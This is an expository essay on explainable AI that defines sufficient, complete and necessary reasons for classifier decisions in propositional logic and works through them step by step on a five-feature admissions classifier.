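# Necessary reasons for classifier decisions: prime implicates of the complete reason

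## What does it mean to explain a classifier's decision in logic?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. A bank might use one to sort loan applications into "approve" and "decline". Many classifiers learn their behaviour from data, and the result can be a forest of decision trees or a large table of numerical weights, which makes it hard for a person to work out why the classifier declined a particular application. The field of explainable AI tries to answer such questions.

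Researchers in one branch of this field represent the trained classifier as a logical formula and derive explanations from it by proof, so each explanation carries a guarantee about every possible input. Necessary reasons belong to this branch. Informally, a necessary reason for a decision is a minimal set of the input's feature values that cannot all change at once without losing the guarantee of that decision. At least one value in the set has to stay the same, but no particular one has to unless the set has only one member. Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, gave these sets their present name and identified them with the prime implicates of a formula called the complete reason.

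### From a trained model to a formula

Decision trees, random forests, Bayesian networks and neural networks work in very different ways, but Darwiche (2023) points out in *Logic for Explainable AI* that each is in essence a function from instances to classes. An instance is one input, with a value for every feature. Darwiche's example is a classifier that takes the results of three medical tests, computes the probability that the patient is pregnant, and answers "yes" if that probability is at least 0.90. Three tests with two outcomes each allow only eight instances, so a table with eight rows can list the classifier's decision for every instance. A small decision graph with no probabilities in it can represent the same function, and anyone who wants to explain a decision can work from that graph.

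A class formula is a logical formula that is true of exactly the instances the classifier puts in a given class. When there are only two classes, one formula Δ is enough, because Δ is true of the positive instances and its negation ¬Δ is true of the negative ones. We explain why an applicant was admitted by reasoning from Δ, and why an applicant was rejected by reasoning in the same way from ¬Δ.

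Classifiers with numeric features can often be expressed in logic, even though such features allow infinitely many instances. A decision tree that compares a patient's age only with the thresholds 18 and 40 treats a patient of 25 the same as one of 30, so for this tree age has three values. How to extract a class formula depends on the type of model, and the extraction can take a lot of computation. For now, we assume the formula has already been extracted.

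Δ describes the function that training produced, including its mistakes. If the classifier learned to favour something irrelevant, Δ will contain it, and explanations derived from Δ will include it. They explain the classifier's behaviour but don't show whether good grades predict students' success in a degree programme.

### Luna's application

Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, worked through a classifier that admits or rejects applicants to an academic programme, and Darwiche and Ji later took it up again. It has five yes-or-no features: the applicant passed the entrance exam (e), is applying for the first time (f), has good grades (g), comes from a rich hometown (r), and has work experience (w). In the notation of logic ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" (one or the other or both), and ¬ means "not". The class formula for admission is

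Δ = (e ∨ g) ∧ (e ∨ r) ∧ (e ∨ w) ∧ (f ∨ r) ∧ (¬f ∨ g ∨ w)

Five features allow 32 different applicants, and the classifier admits 12 of them. One of the 12 is Luna, who passed the exam, has applied before, has good grades, comes from a rich hometown and has work experience: e, ¬f, g, r, w. (Darwiche and Hirth's applicant with this profile is called Scott.) Since all five parts of Δ have to hold, it is easy to check that Luna gets in:

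| Part of Δ | Requirement in words | Luna's characteristics that meet it |
|---|---|---|
| e ∨ g | passed the exam or has good grades | e, g |
| e ∨ r | passed the exam or comes from a rich hometown | e, r |
| e ∨ w | passed the exam or has work experience | e, w |
| f ∨ r | is a first-time applicant or comes from a rich hometown | r |
| ¬f ∨ g ∨ w | has applied before, has good grades or has work experience | ¬f, g, w |

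A characteristic is one feature value of an instance, such as Luna's e or ¬f. The table confirms the decision but does not explain it. Luna meets four of the five requirements in more than one way, so it is not obvious which of the five characteristics the admission depended on, or whether "depended on" has a single meaning here.

### Terms, clauses and what "prime" means

A literal is a feature or its negation, such as e or ¬f. A term joins literals with "and", as in e ∧ g ∧ r, while a clause joins them with "or", as in f ∨ r. By convention, neither contains the same feature twice, so a term never contradicts itself and a clause is never trivially true.

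A formula that joins clauses with "and" is in conjunctive normal form, or CNF. Δ above is an example. A formula that joins terms with "or" is in disjunctive normal form, or DNF, and the same admission function has a DNF too:

(e ∧ f ∧ g) ∨ (e ∧ f ∧ w) ∨ (e ∧ ¬f ∧ r) ∨ (g ∧ r ∧ w)

The CNF lists the requirements that every successful applicant meets, and the DNF lists combinations of characteristics, any one of which is enough for admission.

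One formula implies another if every instance that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. An implicant of Δ is a term that implies Δ, so it describes a set of characteristics that guarantees admission. An implicate of Δ is a clause that Δ implies, so it states a condition that holds for everyone the classifier admits.

The term e ∧ f ∧ g ∧ r is an implicant of Δ, but r is unnecessary because e ∧ f ∧ g already guarantees admission. Similarly, the clause e ∨ g ∨ r is an implicate of Δ, but r is unnecessary because e ∨ g already holds for everyone admitted. A prime implicant is a term that guarantees the formula but stops doing so if any literal is removed, and a prime implicate is a clause that follows from the formula but stops following if any literal is removed. So e ∧ f ∧ g is a prime implicant of Δ, and e ∨ g is a prime implicate. These definitions need some extra care for features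 with more than two values.

Removing a literal makes a term easier to satisfy but a clause harder to satisfy. A formula's prime implicants are therefore the weakest terms that imply it, and its prime implicates are the strongest clauses it implies. Negating a prime implicate of Δ gives a prime implicant of ¬Δ. For example, if everyone admitted satisfies e ∨ g, then anyone who satisfies ¬e ∧ ¬g is rejected.

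It is tempting to think that the prime implicates of a CNF are just the clauses in it. They need not be. Consider

(x ∨ y) ∧ (¬x ∨ z)

and suppose that it is true. If x is true, the right-hand clause forces z to be true. If x is false, the left-hand clause forces y to be true. Either way y ∨ z holds, so y ∨ z is an implicate, although it appears nowhere in the formula. It is also prime. The formula does not imply y alone, since x and z can be true with y false, and it does not imply z alone, since y can be true with x and z false.

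The step from x ∨ y and ¬x ∨ z to y ∨ z is an example of resolution, a rule that takes two clauses, one containing a literal and the other its negation, removes that pair, and joins the remaining literals into a new clause. Darwiche and Marquis (2021) note in *On Quantifying Literals in Boolean Logic and Its Applications to Explainable AI* that adding clauses derived by resolution leaves the models of a formula (the instances that make it true) unchanged. A classical method for finding every prime implicate of a CNF is to repeatedly resolve clauses and delete any clause that contains all the literals of another, until this yields nothing new.

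Luna's classifier has a hidden prime implicate of this sort. The feature f appears in f ∨ r and, negated, in ¬f ∨ g ∨ w, and resolving the two clauses gives g ∨ r ∨ w. This means that applicants need good grades, a rich hometown or work experience to get into the programme, however well they do in the exam, although no single requirement in the table is equivalent to this. The procedure then stops, because f is the only feature that appears both negated and unnegated. Δ therefore has six prime implicates: the five clauses in the formula and this one.

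A formula is monotone if each feature appears in it with only one value. For instance, (e ∨ g) ∧ (¬f ∨ w) is monotone, since f appears only in negated form. Δ is not monotone, and making an applicant more like Luna, whom the classifier admits, can turn an admission into a rejection. Suppose an applicant passed the exam, is applying for the first time and has good grades, but has no work experience and does not come from a rich hometown. The classifier admits this applicant. Changing f to ¬f makes the applicant more like Luna, but the requirement f ∨ r then fails and the classifier rejects the application. This cannot happen with a monotone formula whose literals are all characteristics of Luna, because moving an applicant closer to Luna can turn literals from false to true but never from true to false. Every prime implicate of a monotone CNF also already appears as one of its clauses. Resolution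 never applies to such a CNF, so the clauses that remain after deleting the redundant ones are its prime implicates.

### Sufficient reasons

A sufficient reason for a decision is a minimal set of the instance's characteristics that guarantees the decision. Other authors call it a PI-explanation or an abductive explanation. Darwiche and Hirth define it as a prime implicant of Δ (for a positive decision) or of ¬Δ (for a negative decision) whose literals are all true of the instance.

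{e, g, r} is a sufficient reason for admitting Luna because these three characteristics make every clause of Δ true, whatever the values of f and w. A term can guarantee a clause only by sharing a literal with it, since otherwise some instance satisfies the term but makes every literal of the clause false. We can therefore check the reason by looking for e, g or r in each row of the table's right-hand column. The first three rows contain e, the fourth contains r, and the fifth contains g, so every applicant with all three characteristics is admitted.

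The set is also minimal, because dropping e, g or r would lose the guarantee of admission. Without e, the applicant might have failed the exam and have no work experience, which violates e ∨ w. Without g, a first-time applicant might have poor grades and no work experience, which violates ¬f ∨ g ∨ w. Without r, the applicant might have applied before and lack r, which violates f ∨ r. Checking single removals is enough, because if a smaller set guaranteed admission, it would still do so after a characteristic was added back.

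Luna's admission has three more sufficient reasons, {e, r, w}, {e, ¬f, r} and {g, r, w}, and one can verify each from the table in the same way. The term e ∧ f ∧ g is a prime implicant of Δ and explains why some other applicants get in, but it is not a sufficient reason for Luna's admission because Luna is not a first-time applicant.

Each sufficient reason shows which of Luna's characteristics could have been different without changing the decision, as long as those in the set stayed the same. {e, g, r} means that her work experience and earlier application could both have been different. {g, r, w} means that she could have failed the exam and still been admitted, which is perhaps surprising because the exam appears in three of the classifier's five requirements. A sufficient reason does not directly provide a change that would have led to rejection. Flipping all of e, g and r would get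 Luna rejected, but so would a much smaller change.

### Guarantees and samples

The guarantee in these definitions must hold for every combination of values for the remaining features, including combinations that no real applicant has. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026), an overview of the current state of the logical approach, makes this explicit in its definition with a quantifier over the whole feature space.

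Two well-known earlier methods rely on sampling instead. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which generates altered copies of the instance, runs the classifier on them, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The explanation is a short list of features with weights. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) introduced a method that produces rules. A rule is an anchor if the classifier's prediction stays the same on a large enough share of the samples that satisfy it. The paper sets the threshold at 95% and estimates the share from a limited number of samples.

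Luna's case shows how an anchor can fail to be a sufficient reason. If only e and r are fixed, the other three features can vary to give eight possible applicants, and the classifier rejects only the first-time applicant with poor grades and no work experience. If all eight are equally likely, the rule "e and r" is right 87.5% of the time and fails the threshold. But if the samples come from a population in which the rejected combination makes up, say, 2% of applicants with e and r, the rule passes, even though it omits Luna's need for g, w or ¬f.

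Anchors and LIME explanations often seem not to guarantee the prediction, though how often depends heavily on the dataset. In *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) trained boosted-tree classifiers on five datasets and compared both kinds of explanation with exact ones. They counted an explanation as "optimistic" if it was a strict part of a sufficient reason, and so too small to guarantee the prediction. On a recidivism dataset, 99.4% of the anchors and 94.1% of the LIME explanations were optimistic, compared with 3.0% and 24.0% on a lending dataset.

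I would be wrong to read these numbers as error rates, however.

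## What is the complete reason for a decision?

Luna's admission has four sufficient reasons, and each gives only part of the explanation. Someone who saw only {g, r, w} might conclude that the exam was irrelevant, and someone who saw only {e, ¬f, r} might conclude the same about her grades. A single condition that covers every way Luna's characteristics secure her a place would be better.

Darwiche begins with three requirements for such a condition. It should be true of the instance, guarantee the decision, and be as weak as possible, because a weaker condition leaves out more of the details that made no difference. The class formula Δ meets all three, since Luna satisfies it, it guarantees admission, and no weaker condition does. But Δ would also be the answer for each of the other 11 applicants the classifier admits, however little they have in common with Luna. It describes the whole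 admission policy and contains nothing specific to her, so we need another requirement.

### Two equivalent definitions

Darwiche and Hirth defined the complete reason for a decision as the disjunction of all its sufficient reasons. For Luna this is

(e ∧ g ∧ r) ∨ (e ∧ r ∧ w) ∨ (e ∧ ¬f ∧ r) ∨ (g ∧ r ∧ w)

Later papers usually use a different definition that includes the missing requirement. They define the complete reason as the weakest formula that guarantees the decision and uses only the instance's own characteristics, joined with "and" and "or". A formula about Luna may therefore contain ¬f but not f, which rules out Δ as it stands.

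The two definitions agree. Suppose Γ is any formula that is built from Luna's characteristics in this way and guarantees admission. Multiplying Γ out gives a DNF in which every term consists of Luna's characteristics. Each term guarantees admission, so we can drop literals from it until removing any other would lose the guarantee, which leaves a sufficient reason. Every term therefore implies some sufficient reason, so Γ implies the disjunction of all sufficient reasons. That disjunction is also built from Luna's characteristics and guarantees admission, so it is the weakest formula of this kind. The complete reason is therefore unique, apart from different ways of writing the same condition.

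Small changes to Luna's complete reason show what each half of the definition does. Adding the term e ∧ f ∧ g weakens the formula. It still guarantees admission, but it now covers applicants who get in because they are applying for the first time, which has nothing to do with Luna. If we instead remove the term g ∧ r ∧ w, the formula still guarantees admission but no longer reflects that Luna would have got in even if she had failed the exam.

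### Recovering the sufficient reasons

Darwiche and Hirth also proved that the prime implicants of the complete reason are exactly the sufficient reasons. This may look obvious, since the complete reason is a disjunction of them, but a DNF can have prime implicants that do not appear among its terms, just as a CNF can have hidden prime implicates. The DNF given earlier for the whole admission function is an example:

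(e ∧ f ∧ g) ∨ (e ∧ f ∧ w) ∨ (e ∧ ¬f ∧ r) ∨ (g ∧ r ∧ w)

The term e ∧ g ∧ r also guarantees admission, although it is not in the list. An applicant who satisfies it satisfies the leftmost term if f is true and e ∧ ¬f ∧ r if f is false. Such terms can be derived by consensus, which works like resolution on clauses but joins the remaining literals with "and". Repeating consensus and deleting redundant terms yields every prime implicant of a DNF. Here it adds e ∧ g ∧ r and e ∧ r ∧ w, for a total of six prime implicants.

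Both added terms are sufficient reasons for Luna's admission. If we had kept only the terms of the four-term DNF that are true of her, we would have found {e, ¬f, r} and {g, r, w} and missed the other two. Darwiche and Hirth point out that algorithms that compute just enough prime implicants to represent the class formula can miss sufficient reasons in the same way.

The terms of the complete reason are already all of its prime implicants. They consist of characteristics of one instance, and an instance has only one value for each feature, so no literal in one term is the negation of a literal in another. Consensus therefore never applies. No term contains all the literals of another either, because sufficient reasons are minimal, so the procedure changes nothing.

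Once we have the complete reason in any form, we can find all the sufficient reasons without going back to the classifier. This is useful because the complete reason may have a much shorter form than a list of all the sufficient reasons. For example, if a classifier's class formula is (x₁ ∨ y₁) ∧ … ∧ (x₂₀ ∨ y₂₀) and all 40 features of the instance are true, each sufficient reason contains exactly one literal from each clause. There are therefore 2²⁰ sufficient reasons, more than a million, while the complete reason is the formula itself, which has only 20 clauses.

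### Universal literal quantification

To benefit from the short form, we need to compute the complete reason without first listing the sufficient reasons. Darwiche and Marquis introduced an operation on formulas that does this, called universal literal quantification.

It relies on conditioning, which means fixing the value of a feature in a formula. Δ|x is the result of replacing x with "true" (and so ¬x with "false") everywhere in Δ, and Δ|¬x is the result of doing the opposite. Neither formula mentions the feature any more. The universal quantification of the literal x from Δ is then

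∀x·Δ = (Δ|x) ∧ (x ∨ Δ|¬x)

For a negative literal the two values swap, so ∀¬x·Δ = (Δ|¬x) ∧ (¬x ∨ Δ|x). Quantifying a literal treats the variable's two values differently and imposes a weaker condition than the usual ∀, which requires a formula to hold for all values of a variable.

Consider which instances satisfy ∀x·Δ. If an instance has x, the right-hand part is true automatically, and the instance only has to satisfy Δ|x. This is the same as satisfying Δ, so every such instance in the class stays. If an instance has ¬x, it must satisfy both Δ|x and Δ|¬x, so it stays only if it would be in the class with either value. The operation therefore removes exactly those members of the class that would leave it if their ¬x changed to x. Ji and Darwiche (2023), in *A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features*, note that for two-valued features ∀x·Δ is equivalent to (Δ|x)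 ∧ Δ, which is easier to remember: the instance is in the class, and it would still be there if we set the feature to x. (Features with more values need a longer definition.)

Luna has applied before, so we can try this with ¬f. Conditioning Δ on ¬f makes the clause ¬f ∨ g ∨ w true and reduces f ∨ r to r, which leaves

Δ|¬f = r ∧ (e ∨ g) ∧ (e ∨ w)

The clause e ∨ r has disappeared as well, because r already implies it. Combining this with Δ gives

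∀¬f·Δ = r ∧ (e ∨ g) ∧ (e ∨ w) ∧ (¬f ∨ g ∨ w)

Δ has 12 models and this formula has nine. The three that quantification removed are first-time applicants who passed the exam, do not come from a rich hometown, and have good grades, work experience or both. The classifier admits them, but it would reject each of them if they had applied before.

To get the complete reason, we quantify all of the instance's characteristics, which for Luna means computing ∀e, ¬f, g, r, w·Δ. Darwiche and Marquis prove that the order of quantification makes no difference, and that ∀x·Δ is the weakest formula that implies Δ and can be written without the literal ¬x when negation is applied only to single features. Any formula that guarantees Luna's admission and uses only her characteristics contains none of the opposite literals. It therefore implies the result of quantifying one of her characteristics from Δ, then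 the result of quantifying a second one from that, and so on through all five. The final result also implies Δ and can be written with her characteristics alone, so it is the weakest such formula, as the second definition requires.

### The rule for CNFs

When the class formula is a CNF, we can skip conditioning altogether. First, quantification can be done clause by clause. Conditioning α ∧ β on a literal is the same as conditioning α and β separately, and x ∨ (A ∧ B) is equivalent to (x ∨ A) ∧ (x ∨ B), so

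∀x·(α ∧ β) = (∀x·α) ∧ (∀x·β)

That leaves three kinds of clause to check. D stands for the clause's remaining literals, none of which involves the feature x.

| Clause C | C given x | C given ¬x | ∀x·C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¬x ∨ D | D | true | D |
| x ∨ D | true | D | x ∨ D |
| D | D | D | D |

Quantifying x thus deletes ¬x wherever it occurs and changes nothing else. Doing this for every characteristic of an instance deletes from the CNF every literal that the instance does not have. No clause can become empty, because the instance satisfies Δ and so has at least one literal in each clause.

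In Luna's case the only literal to delete is the f in f ∨ r. The clause becomes r, which absorbs e ∨ r, and her complete reason is

Γ = r ∧ (e ∨ g) ∧ (e ∨ w) ∧ (¬f ∨ g ∨ w)

This is the formula we obtained above by quantifying ¬f alone. The other four quantifications have no effect, because ¬e, ¬g, ¬r and ¬w do not occur in Δ.

We can now derive the sufficient reasons from Γ instead of guessing and checking them. For a monotone formula such as this one, multiplying out and deleting redundant terms is enough. The clauses e ∨ g and e ∨ w together amount to e ∨ (g ∧ w). Combining this with ¬f ∨ g ∨ w gives

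(e ∧ ¬f) ∨ (e ∧ g) ∨ (e ∧ w) ∨ (g ∧ w)

after we drop the longer terms that these make redundant. Adding r to each term produces {e, ¬f, r}, {e, g, r}, {e, r, w} and {g, r, w}, the same four sufficient reasons as before. Luna's rich hometown is in all of them. Given that, she needed any two of the exam, good grades and work experience, or else the exam and her earlier application.

The rule takes a single pass through the formula, but the formula has to be a CNF. The quantifier does not generally distribute over "or" when the parts share a feature, which is why keeping only the DNF terms true of Luna lost two of her sufficient reasons. Other representations of a classifier, such as certain logical circuits, also allow fast quantification.

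To explain a rejection, we need a CNF for ¬Δ. Darwiche and Marquis give this one:

¬Δ = (¬e ∨ f ∨ ¬r) ∧ (¬e ∨ ¬f ∨ ¬g) ∧ (¬e ∨ ¬f ∨ ¬w) ∧ (¬g ∨ ¬r ∨ ¬w)

Suppose Luna did not come from a rich hometown but was otherwise the same. The classifier would reject her, and deleting the literals she would not have (¬e, f, ¬g and ¬w) leaves ¬f ∧ ¬r. The complete reason is now a single term, so the only sufficient reason is that she has applied before and does not come from a rich hometown. It does not include her exam result, grades or work experience. Darwiche and Hirth reserve the word "because" for cases like this, in which one set of characteristics fully explains the decision.

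Darwiche and Marquis extend the method from single instances to groups that share a decision. The classifier rejects everyone who failed the exam (¬e), has applied before (¬f) and does not come from a rich hometown (¬r), whatever their grades and work experience. To explain this decision, we delete every literal except these three from ¬Δ, including both literals for grades and both for work experience. The result is ¬r ∧ (¬e ∨ ¬f), which has the sufficient reasons {¬e, ¬r} and {¬f, ¬r}. For these applicants, not coming from a rich hometown was enough for rejection when combined with either failing the exam or having applied before.

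### Instances that share a reason

The complete reason is a formula, so instances other than the one it explains can also satisfy it. Nine of the 12 applicants whom the classifier admits satisfy Luna's complete reason. Darwiche and Ji call such instances congruent to the one being explained. Two instances are congruent if the characteristics they share are enough to guarantee that both belong to the same class. Two instances can therefore receive the same decision without being congruent.

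Four applicants illustrate the difference:

| Applicant | Decision | Shared with Luna | Do these guarantee admission? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¬e, f, g, r, w | admitted | g, r, w | yes |
| e, ¬f, ¬g, r, ¬w | admitted | e, ¬f, r | yes |
| e, f, g, ¬r, w | admitted | e, g, w | no |
| e, ¬f, g, ¬r, w | rejected | e, ¬f, g, w | no |

The applicants in the top two rows are congruent to Luna and satisfy Γ. The applicant in the third row is admitted and, like Luna, has good grades, work experience and a pass in the exam. But those three characteristics do not guarantee admission, since someone who has them is rejected if they have applied before and their hometown is not rich. The third-row applicant's sufficient reasons are {e, f, g} and {e, f, w}, and both contain f, which Luna lacks.

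Darwiche and Ji prove that an instance satisfies the complete reason exactly when it is congruent to the instance being explained, meaning that the characteristics the two share guarantee the decision. Suppose first that an instance satisfies the complete reason. Then it satisfies at least one of the sufficient reasons in the disjunction. The original instance also has the characteristics in that reason, so the two instances share characteristics that guarantee the decision. Conversely, suppose that the shared characteristics guarantee the decision. Dropping characteristics until the set is minimal gives a sufficient reason for the original decision. The other instance has every characteristic in that reason and therefore satisfies the complete reason.

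With two-valued features, we can also test whether two applicants are congruent by forming every combination of their values on the features where they differ. They are congruent if the classifier makes the same decision about all the combinations. Luna and the applicant in the third row differ on f and r, which gives four combinations. The classifier admits three but rejects the one with ¬f and ¬r, which is the applicant in the fourth row, so Luna and the third-row applicant are not congruent. As we saw earlier, making an applicant more like Luna can turn an admission into a rejection under Δ. The complete reason leaves out exactly the admitted applicants for whom this can happen, and the result is a monotone formula.

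Congruent instances have a reason in common. Saying that congruent applicants are admitted "for the same reason" is less accurate, because it suggests that we could sort everyone admitted into groups, one for each reason. We cannot, because two applicants can each be congruent to a third without being congruent to each other. For example, an applicant with all five of e, f, g, r and w shares e, g, r and w with Luna, and e, f, g and w with the applicant in the third row. Each of these combinations guarantees admission, so this applicant is congruent to both, but Luna and the applicant in the third row are not congruent to each other.

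Darwiche and Hirth have a smaller example in which two applicants have no reason in common. Their classifier ignores hometowns and has the class formula

e ∧ (¬f ∨ g ∨ w)

so it admits applicants who passed the exam and who also have applied before, have good grades or have work experience. Greg passed the exam, has applied before, has poor grades and has work experience (e, ¬f, ¬g, w). Susan passed the exam, is applying for the first time, has good grades and has no work experience (e, f, g, ¬w). The classifier admits both. Deleting the literals that each of them lacks gives

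- Greg: e ∧ (¬f ∨ w)
- Susan: e ∧ g

Greg has two sufficient reasons, {e, ¬f} and {e, w}, and Susan has one, {e, g}. Neither satisfies the other's complete reason, because they share only e (passing the exam) and a sufficient reason holds only when all its literals do. Passing the exam is not enough on its own, because the classifier rejects a first-time applicant who passes but has poor grades and no work experience.

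### Is the complete reason necessary for the decision?

Several of these papers describe the complete reason as necessary and sufficient. Darwiche's tutorial calls it a "necessary and sufficient condition for the decision", and Ji and Darwiche use nearly the same words. It is sufficient because it implies the class formula, so every applicant who satisfies Γ is admitted.

Necessity is harder to defend if we take it literally. It would mean that nobody gets the decision without satisfying the complete reason. Susan is a counterexample, since the classifier admits her although she does not satisfy Greg's complete reason. In Luna's programme, the three admitted applicants who do not come from a rich hometown are also counterexamples. Any condition that is necessary and sufficient for admission must be true of exactly the applicants whom the classifier admits, so it must be equivalent to Δ, the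 trivial answer that the complete reason was supposed to replace.

The two formulas coincide when Δ can be written using only the instance's own characteristics, as in the example with 20 clauses. They never coincide in Luna's programme, because being a first-time applicant helps some people get in and having applied before helps others. The complete reason therefore always leaves out the cases that depend on the value the applicant doesn't have.

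Darwiche and Hirth's original wording is more careful. They call the complete reason necessary and sufficient "for explaining the decision", and argue that it can be neither weakened nor strengthened. A weaker condition that still guarantees the decision brings in characteristics the instance does not have, and a stronger one leaves out some way in which the instance's own characteristics guarantee the decision. This shows that the complete reason is the right formula for explaining the decision, but it does not show that other instances need to satisfy it. The complete reason is necessary in the sense given by Darwiche and Ji's result on congruence, which is that an instance must satisfy it to receive the same decision for a reason it shares with the original instance.

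An applicant who does not satisfy Luna's complete reason, Γ, is not necessarily rejected, which matters to anyone who uses a complete reason to make predictions. Of the 32 possible applicants to Luna's programme, 23 do not satisfy Γ. The classifier rejects 20 of them and admits the other three.

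## What is a necessary reason, and what does it guarantee?

Luna's complete reason covers the applicants who share a reason for admission with her. It also determines which changes would have lost her the place, and necessary reasons make those changes explicit.

Darwiche and Ji define the necessary reasons for a decision as the prime implicates of its complete reason, which are the strongest clauses it implies. Luna's complete reason is

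Γ = r ∧ (e ∨ g) ∧ (e ∨ w) ∧ (¬f ∨ g ∨ w)

This CNF is monotone and no clause contains all the literals of another, so its clauses are exactly its prime implicates. Luna's admission therefore has four necessary reasons: {r}, {e, g}, {e, w} and {¬f, g, w}.

To violate a necessary reason is to change every characteristic in it. If we violate each of Luna's in turn and leave everything else about her as it was, we get four different applicants:

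| Necessary reason | Luna after the change | Requirement in Δ that fails |
|---|---|---|
| {r} | e, ¬f, g, ¬r, w | f ∨ r |
| {e, g} | ¬e, ¬f, ¬g, r, w | e ∨ g |
| {e, w} | ¬e, ¬f, g, r, ¬w | e ∨ w |
| {¬f, g, w} | e, f, ¬g, r, ¬w | ¬f ∨ g ∨ w |

The classifier rejects all four. It would still admit Luna if we changed only part of one of these sets. Any such change keeps r, which satisfies e ∨ r and f ∨ r. If only e changes, g and w satisfy the other three requirements. If e stays and we change one or two of ¬f, g and w, then e satisfies e ∨ g and e ∨ w, and any of the three we haven't changed satisfies ¬f ∨ g ∨ w.

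### At least one member has to stay

Darwiche and Ji write both kinds of reason as sets of literals, joined by "and" in a sufficient reason and by "or" in a necessary reason. The necessary reason {e, g} stands for e ∨ g, so Luna needed to keep her exam pass or her good grades. She didn't need the exam pass in particular, since she would have got in without it. Of her five characteristics, only the rich hometown forms a necessary reason by itself, so it is the only one she had to keep if the other four stayed the same.

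The same set of features can even be both a sufficient and a necessary reason. *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) uses a classifier with four features that answers 1 when at least two of x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 1, and ignores x₄. When all four features are 1, the sufficient reasons are {x₁, x₂}, {x₁, x₃} and {x₂, x₃}, because keeping any two of these three features at 1 guarantees the answer 1, whatever the other features are. The necessary reasons are the same three sets, because changing any two of the three features to 0 changes the answer, while changing only one does not.

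When one member of a necessary reason is lost, the decision depends more on the remaining members. Suppose Luna had failed the exam. The classifier would still admit her, but the complete reason for that decision would be g ∧ r ∧ w, and its necessary reasons would be {g}, {r} and {w}. Her grades and work experience could each have changed before without affecting the decision, but now changing either one alone would reverse it. Necessary reasons apply only to the instance they were computed for, so we have to compute them again after any change, even one that doesn't affect the decision.

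### Why the classifier's own prime implicates are not enough

Luna's sufficient reasons are the prime implicants of Δ that are true of her. By analogy, we might try to find her necessary reasons by listing the prime implicates of Δ and keeping those that contain only her characteristics. Five of the six pass this test:

e ∨ g, e ∨ r, e ∨ w, ¬f ∨ g ∨ w, g ∨ r ∨ w

The list does not contain r by itself, although r is the most important of Luna's necessary reasons. This reason comes from the sixth prime implicate, f ∨ r. The test discards the whole clause because Luna lacks f, whereas the rule for computing complete reasons deletes only f and keeps r.

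Because r is in the list, e ∨ r and g ∨ r ∨ w are redundant. The other three clauses are her remaining necessary reasons.

### Proof of the guarantee

Checking four sets by hand shows that necessary reasons behave as expected for Luna. The general proof relies on two facts about the complete reason: it is monotone, and an instance satisfies it exactly when it is congruent to the instance being explained. We assume that every feature has two values, so the only way to change a characteristic is to flip it. We write δ for the instance being explained, treated as the set of its characteristics, and Γ for the complete reason for its decision.

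**Necessary reasons contain only characteristics of the instance.** Suppose Γ implies a clause that includes some literals the instance δ lacks. Γ still implies the clause after we delete those literals. Otherwise, some instance β would satisfy Γ but have none of the remaining literals. Changing β to match δ on the features of the deleted literals moves it closer to δ, so Γ remains true, but every literal of the original clause is now false. This contradicts the assumption that Γ implies the original clause. A prime implicate has no literals we can delete this way, so all of its literals belong to the instance.

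**Three equivalent conditions.** Let σ be any set of the instance's characteristics, and let δ ∖ σ be the characteristics that are left when we take σ away. The following are equivalent:

1. Γ implies the clause that joins the members of σ with "or".
2. Flipping all of σ, and nothing else, makes Γ false.
3. The remaining characteristics δ ∖ σ do not guarantee the decision.

Suppose Γ implies the clause. Flipping all of σ makes the clause false, so Γ must be false as well.

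Now suppose Γ does not imply the clause. Then some instance β satisfies Γ but contains no member of σ, so β can agree with δ only on features outside σ. Flipping σ in δ gives an instance that agrees with δ on all of those features. This instance agrees with δ wherever β does, so by monotonicity it also satisfies Γ. Flipping σ therefore makes Γ false exactly when Γ implies the clause.

The third condition follows from congruence. The original and flipped instances share exactly the characteristics in δ ∖ σ. The flipped instance satisfies Γ if these characteristics guarantee the decision, and makes Γ false otherwise.

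**Every member has to change.** A necessary reason is a minimal σ that meets these conditions. Since δ ∖ σ does not guarantee the decision, some instance has all the characteristics in δ ∖ σ and gets a different decision. If this instance still had a member of σ, it would differ from δ only on some smaller set σ′. Because σ is minimal, δ ∖ σ′ does guarantee the decision, and the instance has all of those characteristics, so it would get the original decision. The instance must therefore have lost every member of σ. With two-valued features, the only such instance is δ with all of σ flipped, so that flip changes the decision.

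For {¬f, g, w}, this means that if we hold Luna's values of e and r fixed and vary the other three features, the classifier admits seven of the eight resulting applicants and rejects only the one who has lost all three characteristics.

Conversely, if flipping a set of characteristics changes the decision, the remaining characteristics did not guarantee it, so the set contains a necessary reason. Each of the 20 applicants the classifier rejects therefore differs from Luna on every characteristic in at least one of her necessary reasons. An applicant who shares with Luna at least one characteristic from each of her four necessary reasons satisfies Γ and is certain to be admitted.

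Darwiche and Ji prove, as a lemma, that the clause condition holds exactly when the guarantee is lost. They use this lemma to show that necessary reasons are the same as contrastive explanations.

### When the decision survives a violation

The proof depends on minimality, which also keeps the explanations short. For example, σ = {¬f, r} is not a necessary reason because it contains the smaller set {r}. Yet σ meets all three conditions, since Luna's remaining characteristics e, g and w do not guarantee admission. An applicant without that guarantee can still be admitted. If we flip both ¬f and r, we get the applicant e, f, g, ¬r, w, whom Darwiche and Hirth call April. The classifier admits her although she is not congruent to Luna.

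April differs from Luna on r, so she violates the necessary reason {r} and gets in anyway. This does not contradict the proof, which covers only the case where everything outside the necessary reason stays the same. A smaller example from Darwiche and Hirth isolates the effect. Their classifier has the class formula

Δ = (x ∧ y ∧ z) ∨ (¬x ∧ ¬y ∧ z)

and the instance is x, y, z. The only sufficient reason for the positive decision is {x, y, z}, so the complete reason is x ∧ y ∧ z and the necessary reasons are {x}, {y} and {z}. Flipping any one of the three characteristics makes the decision negative. Flipping x and y together, however, produces ¬x, ¬y, z, which satisfies the right-hand term of Δ. The decision is positive again, and its only sufficient reason is {¬x, ¬y, z}.

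Here, the violations of two necessary reasons cancel each other out. Darwiche and Hirth prove that when a decision stays the same after the loss of a necessary characteristic, the old and new decisions have no sufficient reason in common. The same is true when a decision stays the same after the violation of a larger necessary reason, because the two instances are not congruent. Darwiche and Hirth describe such decisions as made for "completely different reasons", which is a little too strong, because the sets {x, y, z} and {¬x, ¬y, z} are different but both contain z.

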